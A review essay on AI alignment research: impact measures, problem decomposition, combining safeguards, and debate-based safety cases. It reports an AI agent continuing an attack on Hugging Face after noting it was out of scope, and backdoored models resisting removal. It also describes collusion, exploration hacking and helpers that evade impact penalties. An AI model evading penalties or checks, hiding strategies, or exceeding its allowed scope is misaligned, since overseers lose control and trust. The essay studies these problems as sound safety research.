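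Turner replied by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own main goal. An agent usually wants power because power helps with its main goal, and it cannot hide an increase in its ability to achieve that goal without giving up the benefit. Armstrong found a way round this too. The agent programs the helper to respond to when it is finished. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the main goal. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts on the goal at once. Working and pausing now lead to the same result, so working on the helper carries no penalty. The problem had survived several repairs, which Turner took as some evidence that it was harder than the others. Turner did not consider this evidence strong, because earlier objections that looked fatal had turned out to be fixable.

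A definition of "helper" would not close the hole completely. AUP measures what an agent could do in future, so the agent can lower its score by restricting its own future actions. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it. The measure therefore needs an account from the theory of agency of what an agent "could" do. Demski and Garrabrant find that such an account is missing for agents that are part of their world.

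Armstrong grants that a large set of auxiliary goals puts many constraints on a helper, but replies that a powerful agent also has many more actions to choose from and only needs to lower its penalty. His examples prove that the loophole exists, but not that a trained system would find it. The gridworlds in which AUP did well gave the agent no parts for building a helper, so those results provide little evidence either way.

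### How free of values a side effect can be

Relative reachability averages over every possible state of the world, so it appears not to require a judgment about which states are good. Suppose a room contains a vase and a dead leaf, and a robot can break the vase or crush the leaf. Each object is either whole or ruined, which gives four states. Breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Crushing the leaf does the same, so the measure counts the two actions as equally bad.

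If the designers instead describe the leaf as three pieces, each whole or crushed, the room has 16 states. Breaking the vase rules out 8 of them, so the penalty is still 0.5. Crushing the whole leaf rules out 14, so the penalty is 0.875. Crushing the leaf now carries a larger penalty than breaking the vase because of how the designers described the leaf. They can correct this by giving the states different weights, but they would choose the weights by asking what people care about.

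Which effects belong to the agent is also a matter of human judgement. A reader of Armstrong's analysis gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things. The reader expected impact measures for complex environments to need specific facts like these. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

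Turner's case is stronger for catastrophes than for vases, because taking control of a country's power stations would change what an agent can achieve under almost any description of the world. A crude measure might be enough to prevent an AI from gaining great power, provided the agent cannot evade it with a helper. But if the aim is to do a job and leave everything else as people would want it, the measure needs at least a rough model of what they want. A system that learns such a model also needs some limit on how hard it searches for the model's mistakes, so each part needs the other. Developers might still make progress by alternating between the two, using a rough concept of harm to support a rough penalty, but nobody has shown that this process would converge on anything safe.

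### Dividing into cases instead

Because of dependencies like these, the alignment researcher Martín Soto objects to splitting abstract problems into components, such as outer and inner alignment. He argues that the components will always interact in some situations, and that the split hides the interaction. He prefers to split the problem into cases, each of which is a whole alignment problem, such as getting a certain kind of good behaviour from a certain kind of training in a certain setting. This keeps the dependencies intact and gives researchers more assumptions to work with, though their results will be less general.

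His main example is Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does much damage and people can correct the system as they go, and high-stakes settings, where one failure could be a disaster. A method for each setting would suggest a method for the whole problem. By contrast, Soto argues that whether a failure is outer or inner can depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. If someone puts a harmless shell around a dangerous AI and calls the whole thing the AI, any failure becomes an inner one, though the danger is the same.

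The helper problem shows why this approach is attractive. We can separate systems that can write or run software or build machines from those that can't. AUP may work well for systems without these abilities, whether or not it works for the others, and engineers can check whether a system has such access without defining agency.

Soto reports the objection that low-stakes settings do not exist, because starting up an AGI anywhere might be catastrophic. He answers that the distinction is still useful for research. He also acknowledges a more serious objection, that all the cases may share the same central difficulty. John Wentworth had defended this view against an earlier proposal to split the problem by how capable the system is. If Wentworth is right, researchers who work through the easy cases will meet the same obstacle in each of the hard ones. Soto expects minds to vary more than this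 but regards the question as empirical.

### Whether outer and inner alignment make the problem harder

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes the division into outer and inner alignment. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Under this division, they first need a way of grading plans that gives top grades only to plans that really produce diamonds, however cleverly the AI looks for exceptions. Then they need to make the AI care only about those grades. Turner argues that both tasks may be harder than the original one, and that neither is necessary.

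An AI that succeeds at the second task cares about high grades rather than diamonds, so it will look for any plan that the developers' grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans always exist for real tasks. Nobody has found a safe grader even for a task as simple as copying a strawberry. Many people take this as evidence that alignment is hard, but Turner thinks it is partly evidence that this is a bad way to divide the problem.

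He compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it shapes. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Developers could therefore use an imperfect reward to produce an AI that cares about diamonds directly. As evidence that this is possible, he points out that people came to care about their friends and families without adopting the brain's reward signal as their goal.

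One objection from readers was that training constantly presents the grader with new situations, and that if the AI hides a diamond from the grader and then gets no reward for being near it, the AI will learn the wrong lesson. The grader would then still need some robustness, though perhaps far less than Turner's opponents demand. Turner asked which situations the grader would have to get right, which is a fair question for both sides. Another reader accepted the chisel analogy but drew the opposite conclusion, that developers have even less control over what an AI ends up wanting than they thought.

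A third reader had always used the distinction between outer and inner alignment as a quick way to find flaws in a proposal, and was surprised that anyone treated them as separate problems to solve. This use seems to be the best defence of the division. Asking whether the reward is right, and then whether the system might learn something else from it, exposes real holes, as it did with the CoinRun agent. But a good solution need not have one component for each question. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano says that in general nobody can look at a system and say which part of it is outer alignment and which part is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a particular two-step plan.

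Turner recommends Evan Hubinger's "training stories" framework, in which developers describe the model they hope to get and then explain why their training would produce that model and not another. The framework also has two halves, but both concern a single training run, so it is close to what Soto recommends.

### The hard part that every plan may leave out

Nate Soares of MIRI divides the problem into parts and complains that almost nobody works on the one he considers most important. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games to pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The systems also give good answers to moral questions. The team seems to have solved the problems of directing an AI, shutting it down and limiting its impact.

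Then one system begins to work well in areas far from its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It keeps its skills but loses its good behaviour in all three respects at once. He expects this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons hold everywhere. He sees nothing comparable that pulls a system's goals towards what people want, and almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. His evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented condoms once they could reason about this. His follow-up essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, reviews current research proposals to explain why he considers the problem neglected, though he finds some promising.

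Soares reports that some people expect governments or other large organisations to have slightly weaker systems first and to be able to contain a dangerous one. He answers that humans abruptly surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. Others object that natural selection had no foresight, and he concedes that developers have a better chance because they can see the difficulty coming. He also responds to the charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn might too, though he cannot say in advance which levels. He admits that most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late.

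That weakens the argument, as does its reliance on one historical case. A recent incident offers some support for a milder version. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. One agent stated that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. The agent had the right concept but did not act on it. However, Soares's prediction depends on a sudden leap in ability, and this account shows no sign of one.

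If Soares is right, OpenMind's tests of its separate parts were nearly worthless, because they all relied on the system staying roughly as capable as it was. Soto would presumably reply that this holds only if very different systems go through the same change, and he thinks nobody can yet say whether they do.

### A proof that two aims conflict

A better method might fill the holes described so far, but an impossibility result proves that no method can provide certain properties together. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves one about helping people without helping those who want to harm them.

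The researchers start from an exchange in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch for, the chatbot described the tactics and gave examples. A malicious user can ask the second question too. A cleverer answer might help only the honest user, and the researchers wanted to know whether such an answer always exists.

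In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs, but they may not be able to calculate their best strategies. The AI can, and it gives advice. Three properties cannot all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice enables the defender to calculate her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still cannot calculate his.
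- No situational awareness: the AI cannot tell who is asking, so both players can get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

A small game shows why. A guard can protect either a vault or an office. A thief gets 3 from an unguarded vault, 1 from an unguarded office and nothing from a guarded place. The guard does best by protecting the vault three times out of four, at random. The thief can use this advice as follows:

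1. He calculates what each target would bring him against the guard's strategy. The vault brings 3 × 1/4 and the office 1 × 3/4, so both bring 0.75. In a larger game some targets would bring less, and he would drop them.
2. His own best strategy mixes the remaining targets so that the guard does equally well wherever she stands. If he attacks the vault with probability q, this means 3q = 1 − q, so q is 1/4.
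3. In almost every game, the number of targets left equals the number of defences in the guard's strategy. The equations then have exactly one solution, and he only has to find it.

Anyone can solve this game without advice, but in a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best strategy. The thief can learn this from the guard's strategy. Mattsson and colleagues prove that calculating the attacker's strategy from nothing is as hard as any problem computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who has the defender's strategy needs only to solve linear equations, which many processors can do quickly in parallel. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that the first task is harder than the second. If it is not, the attacker can also calculate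 his strategy quickly in parallel without the AI's help.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can, and that the game has no unusual ties. It counts as harm only what the attacker can calculate, not what he takes. A guard who follows the advice loses at most 0.75 on average, whatever the thief knows. The people at risk are those who did not ask for the advice or did not follow it, such as a coworker who doesn't know that someone is planning to upset her.

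Any two of the properties can hold without the third. The AI can advise the defender in private, publish its advice, or stay silent. To give up the third property, developers can vet their users, as some already do for their most capable models, or encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it. The AI can also ask questions that an honest user could answer more easily than an attacker could, though an attacker will imitate an honest user if the advice is worth the effort. Developers could also give up some helpfulness by making the AI's advice slightly inaccurate, but companies that compete for users have little reason to offer this.

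An AI can sometimes withhold information selectively without hurting the defender. Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack facts rather than computing power. In one game there are four equally likely situations. If both players know which one they are in, the defender gets 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, for an average of 0.5. She also averages 0.5 if the AI tells them nothing. If the AI tells them the situation only when it is one of the two that favour her, she gets 1 in those and 0.5 in the others, for an average of 0.75.

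Other proofs concern different combinations of properties. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) mentions a result that, given realistic limits on learning, no way of combining people's preferences satisfies certain natural conditions of fairness and independence together. It then examines training that leaves every output possible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. Großmann cites a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a system able to run any program has a given non-trivial alignment property for every possible input. He concludes that people cannot solve alignment once and for all, and that choosing a target successfully would not guarantee that they could build a system that meets it. But he grants that these proofs concern the worst case, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted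 conditions. The proofs may not cover a system whose engineers limit its inputs or know its users.

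## Whether several partial solutions add up to safety

Every method described so far has holes, but developers could still make a system safe by combining methods whose holes lie in different places. For example, a human reviewer might catch a quantilizer's rare dangerous plan. Engineers call this defence in depth and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only if the holes in every slice line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse.

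Several partial solutions add up to safety only if each one is enough by itself when it works, developers can use them together on the same system, and they fail in different circumstances.

### The arithmetic of parts and safeguards

Suppose a division is conjunctive, so that the whole needs every part, and researchers have an 80% chance of solving each of five parts. If the parts are independent, the chance of solving the whole is

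0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If the five parts of a problem are independent, each needs about a 96% chance of being solved for the whole to have an 80% chance. Dependence between the parts can help or hurt. If each part has an 80% chance and the same discovery would solve either all five or none, the whole also has an 80% chance. But if exactly one part fails in every possible future, the whole has no chance, even though each part can still have an 80% chance.

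With safeguards, one success is enough, so shared failures do the damage. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. Now suppose that something with a 5% probability defeats all three at once, and that each still fails 10% of the time overall:

1. Let r be the chance that a safeguard fails when the common cause is absent. Then 0.05 + 0.95 × r = 0.10, so r is about 0.053.
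2. When the common cause is absent, all three fail with probability 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.00015.
3. Overall, all three fail with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00015, or about 0.0501.

The three safeguards together fail about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as the independent ones, but testing each safeguard alone would not show the difference. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the failure rate at about 5%. Adding one that fails half the time, but is unaffected by the common cause, would cut the rate to about 2.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even over more reliable ones.

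For two safeguards with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Even at 5.5%, the second safeguard is worth having, since one alone fails 10% of the time.

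The probability of a common-cause failure is hard to know in advance. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) recalls that an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008 released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow far greater than in the worst incident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. When several protections are designed around the same estimate, an error in it affects all of them.

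Philosophers have applied the same layered picture to human survival. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) considers four ways humanity might survive, including scientific barriers that keep AI from becoming extremely powerful and a ban on the research. If each had a 50% chance of saving us after the others had failed, the chance of disaster would be 1/16, or about 6%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that someone with no evidence either way should put the probability of disaster higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

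### Which failures alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques. They call a condition a failure mode of a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance that the technique will not provide safety, and they consider seven:

- Cost: developers cannot or will not pay for the technique, usually because it makes their systems less capable.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
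- Deception: systems begin to feign good behaviour early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Spillover: narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, as training on insecure code did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging: it is not much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

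In the table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the outputs | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback: a model rates them by written principles | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
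| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering: developers alter a model's internal activity | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits up tasks for AIs, which then learn from the combined result | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

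The two entries for iterated amplification are unclear because Dung and Mai's table and text disagree. The table marks the technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

The three cheap techniques at the top share five failure modes, because they all adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities and need somebody to judge the model's work. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses cost the most, so competing companies are the least likely to use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might use them. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since each makes up for most of the other's weaknesses. But both, like every other technique except Scientist AI, are prone to bad generalisation, and it is unclear whether debate works in practice.

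Some partial solutions may be impossible to combine because they require different kinds of training. Debate and iterated amplification are designed for systems that learn their abilities and good behaviour together, but companies now mostly teach the abilities first. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about how each technique works, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Two techniques that share a "yes" may not fail at the same moment. Debate, for instance, may stop working at a much higher level of capability than human feedback does, which would leave a long period in which debate still worked after human feedback had failed. The table is more useful as a list of combinations to test than as an estimate of risk. Dung and Mai cite one such test, a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model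 a backdoor, a habit of misbehaving only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good answers and training against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove it, even together.

### How often safeguards fail together

Later experiments have measured the overlap directly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of the action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

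The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and they actually did so 1.3% of the time. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their mistakes were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent safeguards. These two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, because 0.105 to the power of 1.3 is about 0.05. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent safeguards, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

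Testing safeguards one at a time doesn't show how much each adds to the others. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule set alone missed a fifth fewer bad actions, but the new rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions on its own but caught a few that the panels had missed.

Language models seem to make the same mistakes in many subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)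 also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as capability increases, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. This is a problem for plans in which AI systems check one another, because people will rely on such checks most when they can no longer judge the work themselves.

Having several models vote does not ensure a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

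These results suggest combining safeguards of different kinds, but that may not be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards of several kinds against attackers who adapted to them. For any two safeguards, they could not distinguish the overlap in failures from the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap occurred because some harmful requests are easier to get past a model and its safeguards than others. If this difference in difficulty is the common cause, a safeguard built on a new principle may still fail on the same cases. Yang's rules looked independent partly because nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of a set of actions from another source.

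### Whether postponing failure makes it worse

Even safeguards that fail at different times might do harm by letting AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, compare this to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up, where a fall would break a few bones, and she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, which could then kill her.

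Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make matters worse.

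It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. One reader discussing Cappelen and colleagues' paper online asked whether this assumed the conclusion. The conclusion does follow almost immediately from the premises, so the argument depends entirely on whether the premises are true.

The premise of certain failure can be relaxed somewhat. Suppose an early failure, which is certain without a safeguard, would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. With the safeguard, AI has a probability s of never failing, and otherwise it fails late. The expected harm is then 100 × (1 − s), so the safeguard is worth having only if s is above 0.9. If the late failure would do only 20 units of harm, s has to be above 0.5.

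Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if powerful AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment may be enough for a failure. These are good reasons to expect that safeguards will never be perfect. But people could stop taking the risk, and the chance of an eventual failure depends partly on how long they continue.

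Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the second premise has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further makes the fall no worse. If an AI's early failure would already kill everyone, postponing it does no further harm and gives people more years to live. They reply that the harm from AI may have no such maximum, because AI could also enslave and torture people.

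They also consider measures that reduce the damage from a failure. They doubt that these could prevent a final catastrophe, since the measures depend on the same fallible people and may also postpone failure. But they allow that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb and also grab them as she fell. A working limit on an AI's impact would be more like a handle than like chalk, since it would make failures smaller as well as rarer. It would be like chalk, though, if it held only for weak systems and led developers to build strong ones.

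The third premise does not fit every safety measure. Another reader objected online that the main measure some people propose is to pause AI development, which would stop the climb. A third reader agreed with the paper and worried that its argument applied to their own alignment methods.

The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first attack to succeed will then be worse. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain in the way the terrorist's other attacks are, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. The argument seems to depend on this reply. One AI disaster would not necessarily end AI development the way a fall ends a climb, so letting it happen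 helps only if people respond by making later disasters less likely or less severe.

Several partial solutions might not add up to safety. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The collider's operators did learn from their accident, and changed both their estimates and their protections, but their machine could not have killed everyone who might have learned from it. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes this distinction about AI, and argues that even if AI improves gradually, lessons from survivable failures still have to carry over to unsurvivable ones.

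The argument is therefore much stronger against safeguards that mainly make developers confident enough to continue than against safety work in general. Partial solutions can be such safeguards, particularly if developers test them only on weak systems.

### Rare failures at scale

A system may also be used so often that even very rare failures add up. Großmann makes this argument against the view that nearly perfect alignment is good enough in practice. If each use of a system has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, then

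chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. In a system used a billion times a day, that would still happen about once every ten days.

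Großmann adds that a failure can spread if systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that behave worse but perform better. He grants that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. How much the arithmetic matters depends on how severe each failure is, since a bad answer every ten days is tolerable but a catastrophe is not. If the failures share a cause, such as a faulty update, they may also happen together, and a long record without failures would then be weak evidence of safety.

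He also argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can form a group that behaves badly. In one study he cites, groups of agents built from models trained to follow ethical principles achieved business goals better than single agents did, but followed the principles less well. Answers that are each harmless can also reveal something harmful when someone combines them. He concedes that none of the group studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

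Großmann therefore treats alignment as one form of risk control among several. He wants developers and public institutions to watch for harm after release, hold the people who deploy agents accountable, and prepare to respond together. For example, AI could make applications and official comments so easy to submit that they overwhelm the offices that read them, even if every system does exactly what its user wants. An office could limit the number of submissions per person, which would work whatever the systems' goals were. Such a limit has different holes from a training method, as defence in depth requires, although a system that can invent convincing identities could get around it.

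## Finding the holes by writing a safety case

A developer who relies on several imperfect safeguards has to show that together they are enough. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketches safety cases for AI systems that nobody has built yet, to find where the arguments fail.

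UK AISI set out the method in a research agenda in May 2025. The team takes a promising proposal for making AI safe and sketches the safety argument a developer could give if it worked. It then looks for claims that nobody can yet support and tries to restate each one as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory (the study of how much computation different problems require), game theory or cognitive science. Finally, it looks for specialists outside AI safety and funds them to work on these problems.

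A sketch should also make the dependencies between parts easier to handle, because each researcher can see from it what to assume. For example, a model might be honest in ordinary use but dishonest in some rare situation that its testers never tried. One subproblem is to find such situations, which the team calls "bad contexts". Researchers who study the insides of models can look for bad contexts without explaining everything a model does, while others design training methods on the assumption that somebody will find them. The team says that researchers can work on most of its problems in parallel, and that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists. This seems optimistic, because the team admits in the same agenda that many of the listed problems are not yet concrete enough to work on.

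The team began with honesty. People could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm, but a deceptive one could hide the facts they most need. Honesty is also easier to define than most other good qualities, and people can sometimes check it.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to let a robot paint a car pink in a garage. Its safety case might contain these parts:

- Top claim: the robot will not injure anyone while it paints this car.
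- Subclaims: it stops when someone comes near, and its paint is not poisonous.
- Side-claim: there is no other way in which it could injure anyone.
- Evidence: the results of 500 tests of the stopping mechanism, and a laboratory report on the paint.
- Defeater: a reason why the evidence might not be good enough. For instance, nobody tested whether the robot notices a child lying on the floor.

Without the side-claim, the two subclaims are not enough to establish the top claim. The company can also replace a claim with one that is easier to support, such as "it stops when its sensor detects movement". It then needs another side-claim that the replacement captures what mattered about the original. The case has a hole wherever a claim lacks evidence or nobody can answer a defeater.

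### A case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems debate an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. For example, if one AI writes a large program, the other might claim that a certain function gives the wrong result. The first AI traces through the function, the second disputes a single step, and they may end up disagreeing only about which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can check that without understanding the program.

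The hope behind debate is that the best way to win is to be right. In experiments with people and language models, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. By 2025, researchers had not found the same benefit when the judges had as much information as the debaters.

The case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does research that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a scientific paper. A separately trained version of the model then debates several times whether the paper is true, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company resets the data centre after each run and keeps training the agent by debate while the agent works. Buhl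 and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, which avoids much of the difficulty with fuzzy concepts.

The case is conjunctive, because it needs all four of these claims:

| Claim | What would support it | Holes |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can | A proof that good enough debaters exist; signs that further training brings little improvement; evidence that the models have not avoided good strategies | Nobody knows how to get evidence that the models have not avoided good strategies |
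| Debaters who play well give correct answers, with few exceptions | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument; tests of human judges | Judges may share biases; small errors may change the answer |
| The agent's error rate stays low in use | Checks that continued training works as intended | None that is serious if single errors do little harm; a large one if they can do great harm |
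| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and of how many the agent could get away with | Subtle sabotage over many runs; runs that coordinate with one another |

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of evidence about avoided strategies a major gap. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it, which they call exploration hacking. Training cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries, so the model's play would stop changing while it was still hiding something. One possible test is to keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's score hardly falls, this is some evidence that it was already playing its best. Buhl and colleagues also assume that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from reaching the best play, but they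 call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

Nobody can check directly whether a very capable agent's answers are correct, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imagined ideal process. This process writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each line of argument. If every claim splits into three at each of five steps, the judges have 243 final claims to consider, while a real debate follows a single path to one of them. The developer has to show that the ideal process finds the truth and that debate gives nearly the same answers.

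The ideal process could itself be wrong. An argument might use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who saw only the ends of the branches would not notice. Judges might share a bias. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, may have no step-by-step argument to support them.

The claim about remaining errors depends on how many bad actions occur in a single run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage would take 50 bad ones. If 1% of the actions are bad, the agent takes only about ten. But if 1% is only an average over a thousand runs, ten of those runs could consist entirely of bad actions. Continued training should prevent this by correcting the agent soon after the debates detect bad actions, but it cannot correct errors that the debates miss. The argument fails if a single bad action is enough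 for a disaster, so the case covers only what Christiano calls low-stakes settings.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They do not expect it to be enough on its own, and suggest that developers combine it with behavioural tests and studies of a model's internal workings.

### Arguments too large to check

One hole in the claim that debate rewards correct answers was known before anyone wrote the sketch. Irving described its discovery to Tom Reed in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. At OpenAI, he had hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. She kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake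 neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that there must be a flaw somewhere, but could not say where if the dishonest debater asked.

Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't find out which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater picks a range, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the debate will probably end at a small range that contains no factor.

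The 2018 theory did not reveal this problem because it assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed the assumption by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. But this loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the whole argument.

### Betting on where the flaw is

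Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what the second debater has to do. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw in the argument of Alice, the prover. He only has to say how likely each of her claims is:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims.
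3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply with Bob's earlier one. Alice gains if he was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other. Bob loses whatever she gains.
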